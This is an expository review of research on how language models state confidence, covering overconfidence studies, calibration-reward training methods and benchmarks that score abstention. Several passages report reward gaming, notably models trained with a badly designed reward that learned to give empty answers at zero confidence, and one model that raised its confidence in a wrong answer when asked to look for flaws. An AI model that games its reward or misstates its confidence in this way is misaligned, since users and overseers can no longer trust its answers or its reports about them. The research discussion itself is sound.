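Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four commercial reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. All four tended to be overconfident, often stating confidence above 85% in wrong answers. This was hard to see on two older benchmarks, because the models were right more than 90% of the time, but it was obvious on SimpleQA, where none of them reached 40% accuracy. SimpleQA contains only short factual questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once.

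Across the five benchmarks, ECE rose as accuracy fell, with a correlation of −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude. A model that gave the same high confidence to every answer would show a correlation close to −1. There are only five benchmarks per model, but the pattern suggests that Gemini's confidence hardly responded to difficulty and Claude's responded somewhat.

Mei and colleagues also varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned, since only these two models allowed it. They report in the abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but their detailed results are mixed. Deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average across the benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose much more.

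The argument that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident relies largely on questions that a model got wrong at every depth. On these questions, ECE rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude between the lowest and highest settings. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals average confidence, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers. That is a fault, but these questions exclude every case where deeper reasoning found the right answer and higher confidence was justified.

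The next experiment added a second pass, in which the model read the first trace in a fresh session and rated the answer without being allowed to change it. One prompt was neutral, and two told the model to look for flaws, one of them with the original confidence hidden. The neutral prompt made average ECE slightly worse, and the two critical prompts improved it. For example, o3-mini had dated an artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence, when the right year was 1969. In a critical second pass, it found that the trace relied on guesses from the artists' biographies and lowered its confidence to 20%.

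The second pass helped o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident. On one chemistry question, o3-mini had chosen a wrong option with 95% confidence, and Claude had chosen a wrong option with 90%. When the prompt asked for flaws, o3-mini lowered its confidence to 75%, while Claude reported no significant flaws and raised its confidence to 95%.

Even the improvements are hard to interpret. Asking a model to look for flaws may lower its confidence in every answer, right or wrong, which would improve the ECE of any overconfident model. AUROC would show whether the second pass lowered confidence more for wrong answers, but Mei and colleagues report only calibration errors. A general drop in confidence might also explain why the prompt that hid the original confidence slightly worsened average ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate.

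### Harder questions and the hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. It can arise without any general bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence, because confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Suppose someone has a 95% chance of answering easy questions correctly and a 35% chance on hard ones, but reports 80% and 50% confidence. They are underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones, and the two errors cancel on average if there are equally many of each.

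*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found the same effect in 11 models on six question sets. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where their average accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest were underconfident.

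Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty within one kind of question. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the correct probability for a guess $k$ and a margin $r$:

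$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

Here $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$ will also reach age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance of dying at age $i$ after reaching it. If half of such people reach 84 and 8% of those die at that age, then age 84 adds 0.04 to the sum. LifeEval therefore has a correct value to compare with every stated probability, which is an advantage over ordinary tests.

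With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the correct probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good.

Michael and colleagues also measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. They defined difficulty as one minus the best achievable probability. A model that made near-optimal guesses but always gave the same confidence would have a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was almost unrelated to how hard the question was. The average slope was 0.732 for the chat models and 0.168 for the reasoning models.

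The reasoning and chat models aren't matched, since some of the reasoning models are larger or newer. But DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share a base model, and R1 had an ECE of 0.031 while V3 had one of 0.124. The chat models were also told to reason step by step, so writing out the steps can't alone account for the difference. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that the kind of reasoning matters more than the amount.

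LifeEval may overstate how much better reasoning models are at judging their own answers. A model can use mortality tables to calculate the chance that a guess falls within ten years of the truth. It has no similar table for estimating whether it has remembered a date correctly, so a model that does well on LifeEval might still be poor at that.

### What explains the disagreement?

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues asked whether they are well calibrated, without testing matched ordinary models. Yoon and colleagues' own data support both conclusions. On their harder trivia set, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 49.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.195, which is poor but better than its ordinary counterpart's 0.297.

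Question difficulty explains much of the rest. If a model's confidence changes too little with difficulty, the model will look well calibrated on a benchmark where it is 90% accurate and very badly calibrated on SimpleQA, which is much harder. Whether a task tests recall or reasoning explains less, since Yoon and colleagues found clear gains in calibration on trivia.

All three studies measured stated confidence. Measuring token probabilities instead could easily have led to the opposite conclusion about reasoning, because the probability of the final answer tends to become less informative after a reasoning trace, as Welch and colleagues found with questions about images.

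More reasoning raised o3-mini's confidence in persistent errors much more than Claude's, yet a second pass helped o3-mini and hurt Claude. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of these differences comes from training, because the companies haven't published enough about it.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Training is a plausible source of the problem. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. A wrong answer also gets the same reward whether the model states it with certainty or with doubt. Kalai and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about ordinary benchmarks.

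Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. With $o = 1$ for a right answer and $o = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% and −0.01 at 10%.

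It isn't obvious that this reward favours accuracy. A model could avoid the Brier penalty altogether by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and a confidence of zero. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. Its expected reward is

$$p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the best confidence is $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. In the Mozart example, Vienna with a confidence of 60% would have an expected reward of 0.36, and Salzburg with 30% would have 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would have a reward of 0.

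The result depends on the reward for being right. Without that reward, the expected reward at the best confidence is $-p(1-p)$, so certain failure scores as well as certain success. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, and it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated at 0% accuracy. A smaller reward for correctness wouldn't be enough to prevent this. If a right answer earned 0.5 instead of 1, a deliberate error would have a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right.

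The log score is proper, but it isn't a safe replacement for the Brier term. The expected reward would be $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ between zero and about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero, would score higher than an honest answer in that range. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next. After training with the log score, it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, training with the log score didn't cause this failure, though the results were slightly worse than with the Brier score, so the risk depends on the task.

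For their main experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They sometimes removed one or both of the paragraphs it needed, so that some questions were unanswerable from the text. They tested the model on similar questions from HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics:

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
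|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness only, the model's ECE equalled its error rate on both HotpotQA and the unfamiliar sets, which suggests it was nearly certain of every answer. RLCR greatly reduced ECE with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on mathematics gave a similar result on mathematics, where ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, but RLCR's accuracy on unfamiliar sets was slightly lower than that of the correctness-only reward.

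RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. To separate the two effects, the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, and its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they had the overconfident, correctness-only model write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement in calibration.

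### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR trains only the confidence a model states after its answer. In *CALIBER*, researchers at Cohere trained models to state a confidence before the reasoning trace as well, with a separate Brier penalty for each stated confidence.

Training compares the early and late confidence with different targets. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds three times. The target for the early confidence is 0.375 on all eight attempts, since nothing distinguishes them yet. The target for the late confidence is 1 on the three successes and 0 on the five failures.

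Swapping the targets should harm the late confidence more than the early one. Individual marks of 1 and 0 average out to the success rate, so they would still push the early figure towards 0.375, but with more noise. Training the late figure on the success rate, however, wouldn't teach it to reflect how the attempt went. The experiment swapped both targets together, so it can't separate the two effects. On familiar mathematics, the swap made little difference to a 7-billion-parameter model, whose ECE was 0.024 with swapped targets and 0.028 with matched ones. On SimpleQA, the model's ECE was 0.529 with swapped targets and 0.296 with matched ones. Matched targets gave the lower ECE on all three unfamiliar question sets, both for this model and for a larger one.

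On the mathematics test, the smaller model's ECE was 0.092 with RLCR and 0.028 with both confidences. These results probably make all the methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers picked the best stage of each training run using the same 1,000 problems on which they report results. On GPQA, which they did not use to pick the stage, the ECE was 0.149 with RLCR and 0.093 with both confidences.

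As the model worked on the unfamiliar sets, its confidence rose by an average of 4.97 percentage points between the two statements when its answer was right, and fell by 3.61 when it was wrong. These changes are small, but they are evidence that the second statement reflects something from the attempt itself.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A right answer can follow from bad reasoning, and RLCR rewards high confidence in it all the same. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to correct this by having the model state a second figure, $r$, for its confidence that the reasoning is sound. Their reward subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

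$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 (q - r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_2\, r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each part. After a right answer, the model loses reward if its two confidences differ. After a wrong answer, it loses reward for being confident in its reasoning.

This reward does not check the reasoning. The model reports $r$ itself, and the only outside information is still whether the final answer was right. A model that reached a right answer through a mistake in its reasoning would earn the full reward by giving 100% for both.

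The extra penalty also removes the Brier term's advantage, which is that a model maximises its expected reward by reporting its true chance of being right. If both weights are 0.5 and an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports about 63% confidence in the answer and 44% in the reasoning, so the reward favours understatement. If a model starts out overconfident, this could reduce its calibration error without improving its judgement of individual answers.

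The results for Qwen2.5-7B look much like general understatement. After training on mathematics with Lee and Lee's method, its ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, while its AUROC was 0.54 with either method. Understatement can't fully explain the results for Qwen3-8B, which improved on both measures. Its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17 and its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69. Lee and Lee's method also kept more of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 54.8% for RLCR and 56.9% for the ordinary reward.

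With only the penalty for wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.15 on unfamiliar questions, slightly better than with the full method. That penalty doesn't include the answer confidence $q$, so presumably the model lowered its confidence in the reasoning, which also lowered its confidence in the answer.

Lee and Lee used another language model to judge the traces and found that RL-ARC improved the match between reasoning confidence and reasoning quality. This result is the most direct evidence for their claim that the method makes reasoning more reliable, but they acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

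### What a calibration score shows after training

If a model is well calibrated without having been trained on its own confidence, we have learned something about the model. After RLCR, a low ECE on similar questions mainly shows that the training worked, and that training may have taught the model little more than its average accuracy. When Damani and colleagues took the correctness-only model and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence, ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. In the *CALIBER* experiments, a larger model trained to state its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508. Both results are close to those of the constant model, which gives every answer the same confidence.

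Unfamiliar questions are a better test, and calibration is much worse on them. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on other datasets. The smaller *CALIBER* model answered only 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, yet its ECE of 0.296 implies an average confidence of roughly 35%. Yax and colleagues found something similar in models that answered without a reasoning trace. On unfamiliar topics, the models' trained confidence followed the consistency of their answers more than their accuracy.

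A model can score well on calibration by accident, even on unfamiliar questions. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions. Its confidence in every answer was between 85% and 100%, as it was on every set, and it happened to be right about 90% of the time on this one.

Such an accident wouldn't raise AUROC, so RLCR's 0.68 on unfamiliar sets, against 0.50 for the ordinary reward, is better evidence that the model learned something general. But it might have learned only to recognise hard questions. Comparing different answers to the same question removes that possibility, because the question is equally hard for all of them. Damani and colleagues did this indirectly. They sampled several answers per question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. If confidence depended only on the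 question, every vote would have the same weight and the result would match an ordinary majority vote. The weighted vote was more accurate on average over seven question sets, so the confidence must contain some information about the particular answer.

It is harder to tell where that information comes from. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether answers were right, some on traces that included the written analysis of doubts and others on traces without it. Among small classifiers, those trained with the analysis did better. At 7 billion parameters, both kinds did about equally well, which suggests that a capable enough classifier can detect the same signs of error in the solution itself.

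## Benchmarks that score confidence and abstention

A training reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives a model no reason to reply "I don't know", and most public benchmarks score answers the same way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it, and proposes a scheme under which abstaining can score better than guessing. Some public tests now score confidence, abstention or consistency, though their headline figures are easy to misread.

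### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Suppose a test includes a question about a stranger's birthday. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess has an expected score of about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever a model has any chance of being right, so a model that maximises its expected score never abstains. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

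The advantage of guessing adds up over a whole test. Suppose two models know the same 60 answers out of 100 and have narrowed each of the other 40 to two equally likely candidates. The first model abstains on those and scores 60%. The second guesses, gets about 20 more right and scores about 80%. It ranks higher, despite making about 20 errors that the first avoided.

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks are scored and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a reply that contains falsehoods. They conclude that adding another specialised test for hallucinations (plausible but false statements) won't help much while the main benchmarks favour guessing.

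The argument is theoretical. It proves what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, but not that benchmarks made today's models overconfident. The closest experimental evidence comes from Damani and colleagues, whose small model became almost certain of every answer when training rewarded only correctness.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors on arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Better benchmark scoring wouldn't supply the missing facts, and could at most encourage the model to abstain where it would otherwise be wrong.

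### A price for errors

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering improves the expected score only above the threshold. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty for an error is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. The paper prints a penalty of 2 here, which must be a slip, because a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. With $t = 0$, errors carry no penalty and the scheme becomes ordinary marking.

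In the Mozart example, a model with a 60% chance of being right about Vienna should answer when $t$ is 0.5, because answering would score 0.2 on average. It should abstain when $t$ is 0.75, because answering would then score −0.6 on average.

The two invented models from the discussion of scoring rules both get seven of ten answers right. The constant model has 0.7 confidence in every answer, and the varied model has 0.9 in its right answers and 0.4 in its wrong ones. If each answers only when its confidence exceeds the threshold, their total scores are:

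| Threshold | Cost of an error | Constant model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The varied model gains points in the middle rows through discrimination. In the last row it loses all seven points through miscalibration, because it abstains on the answers it gives 0.9 confidence, which are always right.

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at any stated threshold, it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstains otherwise. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rate across thresholds, without asking it to state its confidence. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because, if the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model, and no single model is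 best in general.

A single threshold uses little of the information in a model's confidence. At $t = 0.75$, confidences of 0.76 and 0.99 lead to the same decision and the same marks. Using many thresholds recovers the rest, and there is a neat link to the RLCR training reward. Multiply all the marks by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and an error costs $t$. A model with confidence $c$ answers at every threshold below $c$, so its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

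$$\int_0^c (o-t)\,dt = oc - \tfrac12 c^2 = \tfrac12\big[o-(c-o)^2\big]$$

where $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is exactly half the RLCR reward. Threshold marking and that reward therefore favour the same behaviour, as long as the model applies the same confidence at every threshold.

Kalai and colleagues raise some of the objections to this scheme themselves. It treats a harmless slip the same as a dangerous error, and a biography with one false date the same as one that is false throughout. It also has no obvious way to score a vague but true reply, such as "some time in autumn" to a question about a birthday. The right threshold depends on the harm an error would do, which varies between users, so any published threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if everyone knows it.

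A low score is also ambiguous, because the model's confidence estimates may be poor, or they may be good but the model doesn't use them properly when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues' intervention on Gemma is evidence that confidence influences abstention, but it doesn't show that a model can adjust its caution to a stated penalty of 3 or 9.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a prominent benchmark that reports calibration alongside accuracy. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026) describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. About 41% are mathematics, and the rest range from chemistry to Biblical Hebrew. For each question, the model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Another model, o3-mini, marks the answers, and the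 organisers compute a root-mean-square calibration error from the stated confidences. Kalai and colleagues still count HLE among the nine benchmarks that favour guessing, because its main score is accuracy.

In the first results, GPT-4o was right on 2.7% of questions, with a calibration error of 89 percentage points. The best of the first five models, DeepSeek R1, was right on 8.5% of the text-only questions, with an error of 73. Of the later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 21.6% accuracy with an error of 72, and GPT-5 reached 25.3% with an error of 50.

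How the organisers chose the questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. They tried each submission on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and human reviewers picked the final set from those. This lowers accuracy by design, but it also distorts calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The distortion should be greatest for the models used as a filter and smaller for later models, which may make different mistakes.

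Like ECE, calibration error on HLE tends to fall as accuracy rises, even if confidence doesn't change. A model that gives 90% confidence to every answer has an error of 82 points at 8% accuracy and 35 points at 55% accuracy.

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, ran into this problem in April 2025, when two new OpenAI models had much lower calibration errors on HLE than earlier ones. To find out whether the models' confidence had become more informative, they kept each model's answers but replaced its confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100:

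| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

The last column shows the effect of accuracy alone, since random confidence contains no information about the answers. The error in that column falls from 45 to 36 only because the models get more questions right. The models' own error fell much more, from 83 to 34, mostly because their confidence was lower. The confidences o3 gave were spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, and they did no significantly better than random ones. When Han and colleagues sorted o3's answers by confidence, they saw no clear tendency for the more confident ones to be right more often.

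Even random confidence is easy to beat on this measure. If o3 had given every answer 20% confidence, its error would have been close to zero.

The published errors are also slightly too low. A root-mean-square calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. For o3-mini, that gap is 82.6 points, but the published error is 80. All four models show a similar discrepancy, so the software probably leaves some answers out. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

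Han and colleagues then tested whether o3 was underconfident in general, using GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems. It answered 96.7% of them correctly, but its average confidence was only 84% and its calibration error was 24 points. When the prompt also asked o3 to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9 points, although o3 didn't write the explanation. Calibration error therefore depends partly on the wording of the prompt. o3's average confidence was lower on HLE than on GSM8k, which suggests that its confidence did respond to large differences in difficulty between tests, even though it was of little use within HLE.

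Both accuracy and calibration error had improved a lot by late 2026. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, updated 17 September 2026, the top model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 percentage points. A model with the same accuracy could get the same calibration error by giving 94% confidence to every answer, which would not help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

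Comparing the second and third models on the leaderboard is more informative, because their accuracy is nearly the same. The second was right on 46.5% of questions and had a calibration error of 20, while the third was right on 46.4% and had an error of 51. Accuracy can't explain that 31-point difference. The second model's average confidence can't have been much above 67%, whereas the third model's error is what it would get by giving every answer about 97% confidence. The second model is clearly less overconfident. AUROC would help show whether it is also better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but the leaderboard doesn't include it.

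As accuracy rises, mistakes in the answer key matter more. If the key were wrong on 10% of the questions, a model that answered everything correctly with 100% confidence would appear to be 10 points overconfident. Scale Labs expects such mistakes to eventually limit the best models' scores. The September update announced a new edition of HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that its maintainers keep correcting. The new edition replaces some easy questions with harder ones.

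In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its main index of model ability with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 68%. The index uses only accuracy on this set, so confidence no longer counts. The company still includes abstention in a separate index for models that make decisions, which uses HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions with an added option to decline.

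### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores abstention directly. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The model answers without search or other tools, with instructions in the prompt to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

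Another language model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partially correct ones, $i$ incorrect ones and $a$ abstentions, the score is

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

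The score runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds. In Kalai and colleagues' scheme, this is a penalty of 1, so $t/(1-t) = 1$ and the confidence threshold $t$ is 0.5. Ignoring partial answers, a model should therefore answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The prompt doesn't state this threshold, though, and its wording could suggest a stricter one. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on 100 uncertain questions. It would score 40 points by answering them all and 0 by declining them all. A model that declined because of the prompt's warning about errors would score 40 points lower, even though declining might be better for a doctor or a lawyer, for whom an error does far more harm than a right answer does good.

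At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues point out. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8 and 36% accuracy. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, was more accurate, at 39%, but gave so many wrong answers that its index works out at about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but abstained much more, so its index was higher than GPT-5's, at about −6.

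### What the hallucination rate measures

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misunderstand:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get fully right. Because it leaves out the right answers, it can be high for a model that is rarely wrong. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2, while another gets 10 right, gets 27 wrong and declines 63. The first has a hallucination rate of 80% and the second has a rate of 30%, but only 8% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 73% of the second model's.

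For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected others and added new ones, leaving 3,000. Claude Opus 5.5 led at that point with an index of 48. Later results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* give Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get fully right, so its hallucination rate must be above 50%.

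Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third lowest, at 8%. A model that small can presumably answer few of the questions correctly, so it must decline most of them. That is sensible, but it doesn't require the ability to tell which questions it could answer, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

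Including the hallucination rate in a combined score can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the company's main index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9, which is close to Fable 5.2's results, earns $10 \times 0.79 + 5 \times (1 - 12/21) = 10.04$ points out of 15. If it answers one of the nine correctly instead of declining, its score falls to $10 \times 0.80 + 5 \times (1 - 12/20) = 10.00$, even though it gives no more wrong answers. The Omniscience Index doesn't have this fault.

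AA-Omniscience tests recall more than reasoning. A model asked for the heating value of coal coke has to remember it, because it has little chance of working it out without tools. A high index shows that a model knows many facts and doesn't guess too often at the rest. It is much weaker evidence that the model would notice a mistake in the middle of a proof, where the signs of an error would be in its own working.

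### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released by Google DeepMind on 24 November 2026, tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. Its 544 prompts are grouped into families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

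The exam doesn't require models to state their confidence, and it gives no credit for abstaining. It is closer to a measure of answer consistency, but the consistent answer must also be correct.

The strictest score counts a family only if the model gets each of its four prompts right on all four attempts. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and scored 100% when one success in repeated attempts was enough. Their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. The weakest of the 18 models had a strict score 80.1 percentage points below its lenient family score. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

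Some drop is inevitable, because sixteen right answers in a row are harder to get than one. If each attempt had a 97% chance of success, independently of the others, a model would answer all sixteen correctly in only $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of the families. The top models did much better than that, so their failures must be concentrated in a minority of families. This is partly good news for users, since errors that cluster in certain kinds of task are easier to anticipate than errors that could occur anywhere.

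The percentages don't describe easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and favoured prompts on which a failure would look absurd. The leader's 92.4% means that it made at least one mistake in about one family in thirteen, over sixteen attempts. Rojas misreads this as a failure on about one easy question in thirteen.

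Errors in visual perception, rather than in logic or arithmetic, accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with problems that used text and symbols.

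## Binz and Schulz's psychology experiments on language models

Some psychology experiments can show how a person approaches a task as well as how well the person does. Two people may earn the same total with different strategies, and the pattern of their choices shows the difference. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) treated a language model as a participant in several of these experiments. They worked at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen and released a first version of the study in 2022. They tested the largest GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion parameters. Researchers still use the method, though the results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 is very weak by current standards.

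Except where noted, GPT-3 ran at a temperature of 0, so the same prompt always produced the same reply.

### Twelve famous puzzles

The study began with twelve vignettes, which are short hypothetical scenarios followed by a question. In the Linda problem, the reader learns that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and must say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People tend to choose the second option anyway, and GPT-3 did too.

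In the cab problem, a witness says that the cab in an accident was blue. The witness is right 80% of the time, and 15% of the city's cabs are blue while the rest are green. The chance that the cab was blue is therefore

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.2} = 0.41$$

People often overlook how rare blue cabs are and give a much higher figure. GPT-3 answered 0.4.

GPT-3 got six of the twelve questions right, and its other six answers were mistakes that people commonly make. Binz and Schulz therefore classed all twelve as human-like. This standard is easy to meet because both the right answer and the usual wrong one count. When a question had only two options, they added an implausible third, such as Linda being a member of the National Rifle Association, but a random pick from the three would still count as human-like two times in three.

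Small changes to the puzzles led GPT-3 to answer incorrectly. In Wason's card selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the solver must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is A and 7, since only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 answered correctly, but it chose A and K when the prompt listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K. In the cab problem, where the city has only blue and green cabs, it gave a 20% probability that the cab was black.

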